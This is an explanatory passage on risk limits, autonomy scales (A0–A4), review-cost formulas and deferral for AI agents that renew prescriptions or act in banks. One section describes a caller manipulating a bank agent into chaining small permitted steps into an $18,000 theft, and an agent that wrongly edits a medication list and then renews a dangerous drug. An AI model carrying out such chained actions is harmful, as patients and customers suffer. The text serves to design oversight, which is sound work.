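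The comparison is sound only if both rates count the same errors. *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a review of international studies, includes a Danish error rate of 0.23% of prescriptions and a Taiwanese rate of 18.3%, about 80 times as high. Much of that gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Danish figure covers prescriptions that needed correction, while the most common omission in the Taiwanese study was a missing reason for the prescription, which may harm nobody. If one in 50 of the 5,000 errors did cause serious harm, the group's doctors would already be seriously harming 100 patients a year. If leaders see far fewer cases than that, most of the 5% are probably milder errors than those in their own calculation. To get a usable human baseline, they would have to test their doctors and the system on the same requests, with the same definition of a wrong renewal.

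European transport regulators use a comparison of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes their principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. The paper warns that AI developers choose many different baselines, including their own previous models, and that total risk can rise unnoticed as the baselines shift. Suppose the group accepts each new version of its software if the error rate is no more than 10% worse than the previous version's. After eight versions, the error rate could have more than doubled even though every version passed. The group can avoid this by using the doctors' work before the system arrived as the baseline. It should measure that baseline early, since doctors who no longer handle renewals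 may lose practice.

The third possible comparison is with no service at all. Repeat prescriptions account for three quarters of the drugs prescribed in the UK, and patients who cannot get them may miss doses. Suppose that ten patients a year at a rural clinic come to serious harm because they run out of tablets. A system that prevented eight of those harms and caused three of its own would exceed a limit of one serious harm a year, but the total would fall from ten to five. Keeping the system switched off to stay within the limit would therefore result in five more serious harms a year.

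That argument works only if the patients would otherwise go without. If the clinic could hire a pharmacist or prescribe three months' supply at a time, it should compare the system with those options. A comparison of costs and benefits also sets no maximum level of risk, which is one reason HSE combines it with an upper limit on the risk to any individual.

For routine renewals, the best starting point is an absolute limit, along with a requirement that the system do no worse than the clinic's own doctors on the same cases. The absolute limit stops poor human performance from excusing a poor system. If careful testing shows that the doctors cannot meet it either, the leaders should reconsider the limit, because sending all the work back to the doctors could harm more patients. A clinic with no other way to supply its patients could justify a higher limit.

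### What an average can hide

HSE gives an example from domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the public's annual risk of death from gas averaged about 1 in 1.5 million across Great Britain, which is in the broadly acceptable band. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low national average.

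The same can happen with renewals. Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 100,000 renewals, but 30 of them are among 2,000 renewals for patients with kidney disease. Those patients face an error rate of 1.5%, thirty times the limit, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.02%. Errors are also more dangerous for patients with kidney disease. If one in ten causes serious harm, this group alone suffers three serious harms a year. The system meets the 0.05% limit but still exceeds the risk tolerance, because the limit was based on an average of one serious harm per 50 errors. The deployer needs to either set a separate limit for any group whose errors are likely to be more frequent or more harmful, or require a doctor's approval for that group.

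Averages are also poor at showing rare disasters. HSE proposes that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years average only 0.01 a year, so such an accident would barely count toward a limit on average annual deaths.

For the clinics, the equivalent might be a faulty update that doubles the dose for 5,000 patients before anyone notices. If one in 50 came to serious harm, that would be 100 people. If the group expected this once in 1,000 years, it would add just 0.1 to the average number of harms a year. A limit on the damage from any single fault is a better safeguard. For example, the software could stop after every 100 automatic renewals until a pharmacist had checked a sample.

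The FAA has a similar rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and it asks manufacturers to look for common causes that could make several safeguards fail at once. For example, if the renewal system and the pharmacy check for allergies using the same record, both will miss an allergy that isn't in it.

### Whether such limits are too precise

A figure like 0.05% can make a risk seem better understood than it is. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how companies use numerical targets, even in industries with long accident records. HSE lists several ways to get an estimate wrong, such as using too small a sample or assuming that accident rates stay constant as technology changes, and warns that using numbers alone can lead to unsafe decisions. The FAA likewise says a calculation alone is not enough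 to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

AI makes the problem worse in two ways. Its errors are often correlated, so an average of one serious harm a year could mean nineteen years without one and then a fault that harms 20 patients. Its error rate can also change when its inputs do. If a laboratory starts to report potassium in a different format, the error rate measured last year may no longer apply.

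An organisation that refuses to state a numerical limit still applies one. If tests show an error rate of 0.3% and the clinics let the system act alone, they have accepted about six serious harms a year by their own estimates, even if nobody has calculated the figure. AI developers also leave their limits unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at 0% for stating its risk tolerance quantitatively. The framework only implies a tolerance, by referring to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks", so outsiders cannot tell how likely such harm would have to be before the developer held a model back.

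This reply is a good argument for writing the limit down, but it does not show that 0.05% is the right figure. The clinics can deal with much of the uncertainty by calculating a range. Suppose the doctors think that between one in 20 and one in 200 wrong renewals causes serious harm. The maximum error rate then lies between 0.02% and 0.2%. A system with a measured rate of 0.3% fails across this whole range and one at 0.01% passes, so the uncertainty about severity does not change either decision. If a system's measured rate falls within the range, it is sensible to keep human approval until the doctors have better evidence about severity.

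A range for severity does not address correlated errors or changing inputs. The limit on damage from a single fault helps with correlated errors. For changing inputs, the clinics should list in advance the changes that would make their test results out of date, such as a new laboratory, a software update or an addition to the drug list. After such a change, they should again require approval for the affected renewals until they have repeated the tests.

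## Sorting actions by consequence and autonomy

The clinics' 0.05% error limit covers only renewals. An agent that handles repeat prescriptions may also message patients, book blood tests, correct medication lists and propose new doses, and working out an error limit for each would take a long time. A deployer can save much of that work by sorting the actions first. Some are so harmless that requiring a signature would waste a doctor's time, and some are so dangerous that no test the clinic could realistically run would justify acting without a signature, so the deployer needs to calculate limits only for the rest.

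Sorting an action requires judging separately how much harm it could do and how much of it the system may carry out before a person approves.

### Six factors

*Severity* is how badly an error could hurt someone. If an agent gets the time of an appointment wrong, the patient loses a morning, but if it renews a tablet that raises potassium for a patient whose kidneys are failing, her heart may stop. The deployer should judge by the worst plausible error, since the typical error is mild for both actions. Judging by the worst imaginable error would put every action in the top class, because a patient could die in a car crash even on the way to a mistaken appointment.

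In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a test of *reversibility* that covers more than whether someone can cancel an action. It applies to AI that takes physical action, such as repositioning a patient. A failure is recoverable if staff can detect it, interrupt it, and either reverse it or treat its effects, and if the harm stays within bounds. Liu and Liu argue that a system needs proven competence, but that the recoverability of its plausible failures should limit what it may do. If an action does not pass the test, the hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise it.

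The test also works for prescriptions. A clinic can cancel a wrong renewal in a minute, but that doesn't help if nobody notices the error until the patient collapses. The clinic could have a pharmacist read through the day's renewals each evening, ask the pharmacy to hold the tablets overnight, and supply 28 days' worth instead of 90. These steps could move the action into a lower class, even though they don't make the AI more accurate.

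The *number of people affected* should include everyone a single mistake can reach. Renewing a prescription affects one patient, but adding a drug to the list that the system may renew affects every patient who takes that drug. Deployers can easily overlook actions like this because they look like routine maintenance.

*Permissions* are what the system's account lets it do, regardless of its instructions. If the clinic tells an agent never to change a dose but gives it an account that can, the clinic should classify it as an agent that changes doses, so that the class doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

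*Speed* makes errors harder to contain. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook for academic medical centres, agents' failures are faster, harder to trace and more likely to spread before anyone notices than those that follow when a clinician misreads an AI recommendation. But some actions have to be fast. If a system pages the emergency team when a patient's blood pressure collapses, waiting for approval could kill the patient, while a false alarm would take a few minutes of the team's time. Urgency alone is therefore a poor reason to require approval.

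Sorting actions by the *degree of human oversight* can be circular. If the clinic puts dose changes in a low class because a doctor signs each one, a manager may later see "low" and remove the signature. The clinic can avoid this by classifying each action as though nobody will check it, and then choosing the check. It should also consider how well anyone could check the action. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four tiers for delegating clinical tasks. The lowest tier leaves the work to physicians and includes tasks whose results are hard to verify.

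### One agent, two classes

The same agent might renew a blood pressure tablet on Monday and double the dose on Tuesday:

| Factor | Renews at the same dose | Doubles the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually mild, because the patient already takes the drug | Can cause fainting, falls or kidney damage |
| Reversibility | The clinic can cancel before collection and stop later doses | The same, but harm may follow the first few doses |
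| People affected | One per action | One per action |
| Permissions | Resend an existing prescription | Write a new one |
| Speed | Dozens an hour | Dozens an hour |
| Ease of checking | A pharmacist compares it with the last prescription | A doctor needs recent readings and the reason for the change |

The model, the number of patients and the speed are the same in both columns, but the dose change belongs in a higher class because the harm is worse, arrives sooner and is harder for a reviewer to foresee.

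An action's class can also change with the patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose that the same system act alone on some cases and only support clinicians on others, according to criteria set beforehand. At the clinic, the same renewal might go out automatically for a healthy 50-year-old but wait for a signature if she had kidney disease.

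Adding up scores for the factors can rank a dangerous action below a minor one. Suppose the clinic scores severity, reversibility, people affected, permissions and speed from 1 to 3, with 3 the most worrying. Stopping one patient's epilepsy drug might score 3, 3, 1, 2 and 1, a total of 10. Sending appointment reminders to every patient might score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3, a total of 11. The reminders would then need stricter control than stopping the drug, which could cause a fatal seizure. A better rule puts an action in the top class if it could cause death or lasting injury before staff could intervene, whatever its other scores.

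### The clinical scale from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, offers a medical scale for the second judgement, how much the system may do. It has fewer levels than the ten-level scale of 1978. It classifies one action in one workflow, so a single product can occupy several levels. The last column gives clinical examples.

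| Level | Name | Prescription example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the patient's potassium results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewal, and the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription, which goes out when the doctor signs |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends renewals of listed drugs without a signature on each |
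| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over months and adapts the treatment |

A system's level depends on whether it has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu use three further features to describe a system within its level: how strongly it influences the decision, how long its actions extend over time, and how far it can adapt its own scope.

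At A2, unlike A1, the system prepares actions in executable form. A doctor decides at both levels, but at A2 she can issue a bad prescription with a single click. At A1 she has to write it out first, and may notice the problem while typing.

The boundary between A2 and A3 is the autonomous action threshold. Below it, a person must give authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. Above it, the system can act without any such authorisation at the time. These words settle several arrangements that look like approval:

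- The system sends a renewal after two hours unless the doctor objects. Her silence is not explicit authorisation, so this is A3.
- The medical director signs a protocol that covers all renewals of ten drugs. She has authorised a policy and never seen the individual patients, so this is also A3.
- A doctor selects 60 waiting renewals and clicks "approve all". The software records 60 signatures, but she has not considered 60 cases. The clinic designed an A2 system and is running it as A3.

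The last arrangement is the hardest to detect, because the design documents and the screen both show a signature. To detect it, the clinic would have to check how long doctors spend on each request and whether they open the record.

Utah may write a similar boundary into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state posted on 24 November for its 2027 session. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider's review. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if it covers "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient, so approving 60 renewals unread would not qualify.

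### What has to replace the signature

At A3, no clinician has judged the individual case, so the clinic needs other reasons to believe the action is safe. Liu and Liu propose two documents to provide them.

An *automation scope of practice* records what the system may do and under which conditions. The name comes from the rules that define what a nurse or pharmacist may do. In its version, the clinic would list the limits it has already set on drugs, doses and patients for renewals, and add operating conditions, such as a working laboratory connection. It would also state what the system may not do, such as change a dose or add a drug to the list.

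An *autonomy safety case* supports that authority with evidence from the place where the system will work, and states the remaining risks. Safety cases are long established in fields such as nuclear power, where an operator gives evidence for each step of a structured argument that a plant is safe enough. The clinic might argue that wrong renewals stay under 0.05%. It would need to support this with a test on its own patients' records, because a developer's results from another hospital would not be enough. It would also disclose that the test included few patients over 85, or that the system has no record of drugs bought abroad.

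Staff can also use the two documents to decide when to take authority back. If the laboratory connection fails, a condition in the scope of practice no longer holds. The clinic could then withhold renewals until the connection returns, or lower the system to A2 so that a doctor can look up the results herself. Liu and Liu's proposed controls include withholding, downgrading and suspending actions.

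### Classifying four clinical actions

A system that detects a fall in a patient's kidney function and suggests stopping a drug is A1. The suggestion may influence the doctor heavily, but she has to stop the drug herself.

When a system prepares an order for a CT scan and the order goes to radiology after a doctor has read the case and signed, the action is A2. If radiology staff could see the unsigned order and began to act on it, the action would move to A3 even though no one had changed the software.

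*A system books a blood test for every patient whose last one was more than a year ago.* This is A3 because no one authorises the individual bookings.

*A system adjusts a patient's blood pressure treatment for six months using readings she takes at home.* If it can revise its own plan, this is A4. If it only selects doses from a fixed table that her doctor approved, A3 is a better fit. Careful assessors could disagree about a system that uses fixed tables but decides for itself when to switch the patient from one to another.

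The blood test has a higher level than the CT scan, yet a needless scan does more harm than a needless blood test. The scale measures authority and is silent about danger, which is why a deployer needs both judgements. It can then use the consequence class to limit the level. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* observes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change with autonomy, so the clinic has to write this rule itself. A cautious one might be:

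| Consequence if nobody checks | Example | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and easily corrected | Booking a routine blood test | A3 |
| Occasionally serious, usually recoverable | Renewing a listed drug at the same dose | A2, or A3 once tests meet the limit |
| Often serious, or hard to correct in time | Doubling a dose | A2 |
| Possibly fatal before staff could intervene | Stopping an epilepsy drug | A1 |

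The arithmetic matters most in the second row. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, so the clinic may give the system more autonomy after a good test result but does not have to.

Nobody has yet shown that the scale makes care safer. Liu and Liu applied the scale to documented systems and invented scenarios only to illustrate their reasoning. They call for independent studies of whether assessors agree with one another, how much work the method creates and how it affects care.

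### Autonomous AI on a medical bill

A hospital buying software will also meet the word "autonomous" in billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for procedures, and in 2022 it introduced three categories for the work that AI does:

- *Assistive* software detects relevant data, for example by marking a possible nodule on a scan, without analysing it.
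- *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data, for example by calculating how well a heart pumps.
- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician taking part at the time.

The categories record who did the interpreting, which insurers need to know before they pay, but they are less useful for deciding what needs approval. At the lowest of the AMA's three levels of autonomous software, the software offers a diagnosis or options that a clinician must act on. A program that finds diabetic eye disease in a photograph but leaves the referral to a doctor can therefore be autonomous for billing and only A1 on the clinical scale. At the highest level, the software starts managing the patient and the physician must take the initiative to contest it, which puts it at A3 or above. The agent that books blood tests is also at A3, though it interprets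 almost nothing.

A hospital that sees "autonomous" in a brochure should ask what happens after the software reaches its conclusion. (The AMA's newer governance framework for agentic AI, which holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026), is a separate document.)

### How US bank examiners look at it

Banks face the same sorting problem. On 4 November, the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for bank examiners. The framework covers uses such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

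The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests that banks might classify agents by those consequences, by how much agency the bank has given them, and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

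The simple agent might be a short program that pays any invoice under $5,000 from an approved supplier. No engineer would call it intelligent, but if a fraudster gets onto the supplier list, it will pay every invoice he sends under that limit. The drafting model may invent a figure in a memo, but the bank loses nothing until an employee relies on it. This difference between the two systems shrinks if employees stop checking the memos. A loan officer who copies an invented income figure into a decision gives the drafting model much of the influence that the bank meant to withhold.

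*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a fuller list of factors. A bank may consider the consequence of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions. It may also consider whether anyone can explain the output, where the model and data came from, and which other systems depend on them. Hospitals could also use the last factor, because an error in a medication list spreads to every program that reads it.

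The framework ends with a sample method for sorting uses into risk tiers and sample definitions of the tiers. Under the OCC's factors, a bank might put the drafting tool near the bottom. An agent that freezes suspicious card payments would rank higher because it can strand a customer at a petrol station, though staff can lift the freeze within minutes. An agent that sends large wire transfers would rank near the top because the money may be unrecoverable within hours. Banks have an advantage over clinics here because they can often repay a customer in full.

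The OCC describes two forms of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an action before the system takes it, or an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" generally means that someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene supervises the system while it acts. An employee watching a thousand payments a minute lacks that practical ability, even if she has a stop button. A bank may choose between the two forms according to consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work.

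None of this binds a bank. The framework sets no requirements or enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Nor do they have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises that the document offers insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank about to let an agent move money has an obvious interest in knowing that. (The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it, which would be A2 on the clinical scale.)

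The framework partly fills a gap that federal regulators left in April, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on the risks of statistical and financial models, most of which dated from 2011. The new guidance is not enforceable. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing rapidly, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it is excluded too. That exclusion alone would rule out the invoice program, although it is the kind of system that the OCC now describes as potentially the riskier one.

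### Where software developers keep the signature

Regulators and researchers design these scales, but people who work with AI also have views on where the boundary belongs. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed professional developers at Microsoft for *You Shall Not Pass!*. They invited 8,000, received 1,193 responses and kept the 448 that passed quality checks and included usable written answers. The developers described where they wanted AI over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels by majority vote, and two researchers checked a sample.

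In 74% of the answers, developers would let AI do no more than produce work that took effect after they approved it. In 10%, they would let AI decide and act unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. So in most of the answers where developers did not require approval, they did not keep a veto either.

Developers accepted more autonomy for testing, code review and security work than for writing code. They accepted much less for design and planning, which they saw as hard to reverse, and less again for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. They were less willing to let AI produce the work at all when they felt more accountable for the task. They were also less willing to make their own approval optional when they identified more with the task, but more willing when it was mentally demanding. That last result is worrying for hospitals, because the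 cases that exhaust a doctor are often the ones in which a machine's error is hardest to see.

Developers with a higher tolerance for risk or more experience with AI also accepted more autonomy. But the measured traits, the task and the developers' feelings about it together explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Accounting for consistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%, which suggests that the boundary depended heavily on which developer was answering.

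The survey measured preferences, which are not evidence that an arrangement is safe. All the participants worked for one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Software teams can also undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version, which a doctor cannot do for a patient. Still, the differences between individuals are a good reason not to let each clinician choose their own threshold. Otherwise, patients of a doctor who accepts more risk will get a different standard of protection from patients of a cautious doctor, and neither standard may match the risk tolerance that the clinic's leaders set.

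### When assessors disagree

A committee that classifies actions can have the same trouble. Suppose two assessors at the clinic each sort the same 100 actions and decide that 10 need approval. If they both chose five of the same actions, and each chose five that the other did not, they would still agree on 90 of the 100.

Researchers correct for this with *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

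kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both assessors had labelled actions at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessors disagreed about ten of the 15 actions that at least one of them wanted a person to approve.

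Precise rules help people classify actions consistently. In the developer survey, two researchers sorted written answers using a fixed sequence of tests, such as whether the developer required approval before the AI proceeded. Their agreement was 0.94 on a version of kappa. Sorting real systems is harder because the assessor has to find out how people use them. A clinic can still have two people classify a sample of actions independently, discuss each mismatch, and apply the stricter class until they agree.

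The same level number can also mislead assessors because it means different things on different scales. On the developers' scale, level 3 work takes effect only after a person signs off, whereas A3 on Liu and Liu's scale is the first level that doesn't require sign-off. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses level 3 for systems that carry out a task after a dentist has started it, under the dentist's supervision and with checkpoints before irreversible steps, such as an implant robot following a plan the dentist approved for that patient. A hospital that wrote "level 3 permitted" into a policy could mean any of these.

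Even a well-defined autonomy level leaves a lot out. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. This is more cumbersome than one number, but a buyer could tell whether "high autonomy" meant a robot that moves by itself or one that nobody supervises.

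### When harmless actions add up

Classifying actions one at a time has a more serious weakness, because an agent can do great harm through steps that are each classed as low-risk. Suppose a bank lets an agent update a customer's phone number, reset a password and make transfers of up to $1,000. Staff can correct a phone number, password resets are routine, and the transfers are small. But a caller pretending to be the customer could persuade the agent to do all three in that order. Twenty transfers of $900 would then take $18,000 from the account, with each transfer under the limit.

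An agent at a clinic can cause harm even without an attacker. While updating a patient's medication list, it might mark an old heart drug as stopped because nobody has renewed it lately, although the patient still takes it from a supply the hospital gave her. The next week, the agent checks a renewal request for another drug against the list, finds no interactions, and renews it, even though the two drugs are dangerous together. The agent was authorized to take each step, and a reviewer who looked only at the renewal would have found nothing wrong.

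Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly only about 90% of the time. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that healthcare organisations have to govern the steps an agent takes as well as its answer, because AI can now carry out a sequence of actions instead of only recommending one.

A deployer can start by identifying the worst result the agent could reach using all its permissions, in any order, and classify the agent's whole task by that result. If the result is unacceptable, the deployer can split the permissions so that the agent that corrects medication lists cannot also renew prescriptions. It can limit totals, such as $1,000 per customer per day, as well as single actions. It can also require approval at the last step before the harm becomes hard to undo. For the bank, that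 step would be the first transfer after a change of phone number, and for the clinic, any renewal that relies on a medication list the agent has recently changed.

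## Calculating when a system should act or ask

A routine prescription renewal is risky enough that a doctor's signature can be useful, but not so risky that a doctor must always sign. Whether the system should send one without approval depends on how often it makes errors, how much harm they do, how many a doctor would catch, and what the doctor's check costs. A deployer can combine these in a short formula.

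### When a check is worth its cost

For a single renewal, let

- *p* be the chance that the system's action is wrong,
- *L* be the average harm, in dollars, if a wrong action takes effect,
- *r* be the cost of a review, including the cost of delay, and
- *d* be the *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong actions that the reviewer stops.

If the system acts alone, the expected harm is pL. If a doctor reviews the renewal, she misses a share 1 − d of the errors. The expected harm falls to (1 − d)pL, but the clinic also pays r. Assuming for now that she never blocks a correct renewal, review is cheaper when

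(1 − d)pL + r < pL

which simplifies to dpL > r. In words, the harm that the review prevents has to exceed its cost. The system should therefore act alone when

p < r ÷ (dL)

Suppose that a serious harm costs $500,000, counting treatment, lost earnings and suffering. The doctors estimated earlier that one wrong renewal in 50 causes serious harm, so L is $10,000 (ignoring milder harms). Let r be $5, to cover a minute or two of a doctor's time and a short delay. If the doctor catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.0625%, or one wrong renewal in 1,600. If she catches only 15%, the threshold rises to 0.33%, or one in 300.

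A worse reviewer justifies more autonomy for the system because her review prevents less harm. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, the weaker reviewer prevents only $1.50 of expected harm for each $5 the clinic spends on her. Improving the review may well be better than abolishing it, but the formula compares acting alone only with the review the clinic already has.

Reviewers also stop some correct actions. If b is the share of correct renewals that the doctor blocks and W is the harm from each, review is worth its cost when

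dpL > r + (1 − p)bW

Suppose a doctor blocks 1% of correct renewals, and each mistaken block costs $200 in wasted appointments and missed doses. This adds about $2 to the cost of every review. The threshold rises from 0.0625% to about 0.09% for the doctor who catches 80% of errors, and from 0.33% to 0.47% for the one who catches 15%. In 100,000 renewals with an error rate of 0.1%, the doctor who catches 80% of errors would block 80 wrong renewals and 999 correct ones.

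Few organisations count both. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends doing so for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The records should distinguish errors the reviewer corrected, errors she accepted, correct outputs she needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases she passed to someone else. A clinic could estimate d and b from the same kinds of records, but a second person would need to recheck a sample of approved renewals because the first reviewer cannot report errors she missed.

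The formula also treats each action as separate, but errors can spread, as when an agent wrongly marks a drug as stopped and later relies on that entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed. In this model, the lowest-cost policy is to review either everything or nothing if errors don't spread, but reviewing only some actions can cost less if they do. In one example, reviewing about a fifth of the actions is best even though the initial harm per unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of a review.

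### Why the cost test is not enough

The group of clinics also has a limit of 0.05% on wrong renewals that take effect, which it derived from its tolerance of one serious harm a year. Suppose the system's error rate is 0.1%. For 100,000 renewals, and leaving out wrongly blocked ones, the results are:

| Arrangement | Wrong renewals that take effect | Error rate | Harm plus cost of review | Within the limit? |
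|---|---|---|---|---|
| System acts alone | 100 | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | No |
| Doctor catches 80% | 20 | 0.02% | $700,000 | Yes |
| Doctor catches 15% | 85 | 0.085% | $1,350,000 | No |

With the better reviewer, the group should choose review, because it is both cheaper and within the error limit. With the weaker one, letting the system act alone is $350,000 cheaper than review and passes the cost rule, since 0.1% is below the threshold of 0.33%. But acting alone would cause twice as many errors as the group tolerates, and adding the weaker review would still leave too many. The group should therefore not deploy the system, with or without the weaker review, until it has improved the software, improved the review or narrowed the range of renewals.

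The cost test can favor the cheaper of two arrangements even if both are too dangerous. The tolerance test shows whether an arrangement is safe enough, but not whether it wastes money. For example, if the system's error rate were 0.01%, it would meet the limit without a doctor's review, and the better doctor's reviews would cost $500,000 to prevent $80,000 of harm.

A deployer should therefore discard every arrangement that exceeds its limit and choose the cheapest of those that remain, including leaving the work to people. Sometimes this means paying for a review that costs more than the harm it prevents. At an error rate of 0.055%, letting the system act alone is slightly cheaper than review by the better doctor, but it exceeds the 0.05% limit. Keeping to the limit would cost the group about $60,000 per 100,000 renewals.

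The limit also gives the lowest acceptable catch rate, which is 1 − (limit ÷ p). At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers have to catch at least half of the errors. The group can test whether its doctors meet that rate before it buys anything.

Lonkar similarly separates the two tests for financial documents. A system must pass a separate test for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts or account numbers, and a high overall score cannot make up for failing one. Otherwise, software could read thousands of words of small print perfectly, turn a payment of 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and still score well overall.

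### Estimating the risk of a single case

So far p has been an average, which forces the clinic to review every renewal or none. The clinic can do better if it knows which renewals are risky. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 are simple, with an error rate of 0.02%, and the other 10,000 are complicated, with a rate of 0.82%. The average is still 0.1%. If the better doctor reviews only the complicated renewals, about 34 errors take effect instead of 20, which is still within the limit. The cost of review falls from $500,000 to $50,000, and the total cost from $700,000 to about $394,000.

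The classic rule for this choice comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns machines that recognise patterns and may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on losses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the machine should give its most likely answer when the probability that it is right exceeds 1 − c, and otherwise decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a c of 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. It doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%, because the decision is the same.

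At the clinic, a review costs $5 and a wrong renewal $10,000, so c is 0.0005. Under Chow's rule, the system should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05%, which matches the group's limit only by coincidence. Chow's rule is the earlier formula with a catch rate of 100%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the cost of asking can vary from case to case. For example, a review that costs $5 on a weekday might cost $50 on a Saturday night, when it means waking a doctor.

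*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes of data. A clinic might likewise set a stricter threshold for drugs on which its system tends to be overconfident.

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 1,000 renewals a 0.1% chance of error, about one will be wrong. Checking this takes a lot of data, since even 10,000 such renewals would contain only about ten errors. A system could also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which renewals a doctor should see, if it assigned every renewal the average risk of 0.1%.

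### Learning when to defer

*Deferral* means that the system hands a case to a person instead of acting on it. Chow's rule gives deferral a fixed penalty, but doctors make mistakes too, and cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for them. It is better to compare how likely the system and the doctor are to be right about each case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes *learning to defer*, in which a model learns from the past performance of both the AI and the experts which cases to hand over, to minimise the combined penalty for errors and deferrals.

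The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed largely at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small model that determines when to use it. That model learns from past cases that include the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinicians where they do better. It also smooths the estimates, because otherwise a handful of cancer cases could determine which scores lead to deferral.

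The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC found as many cancers as that procedure, with 25% fewer false alarms and 66% less work for clinicians.

The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems but did not improve on the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To check whether a better rule would have helped, the team let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, which would be invalid in a normal evaluation, and still found almost no room for improvement. Deferral helps only if people are right in enough of the cases where the system is wrong and the confidence score helps identify those cases.

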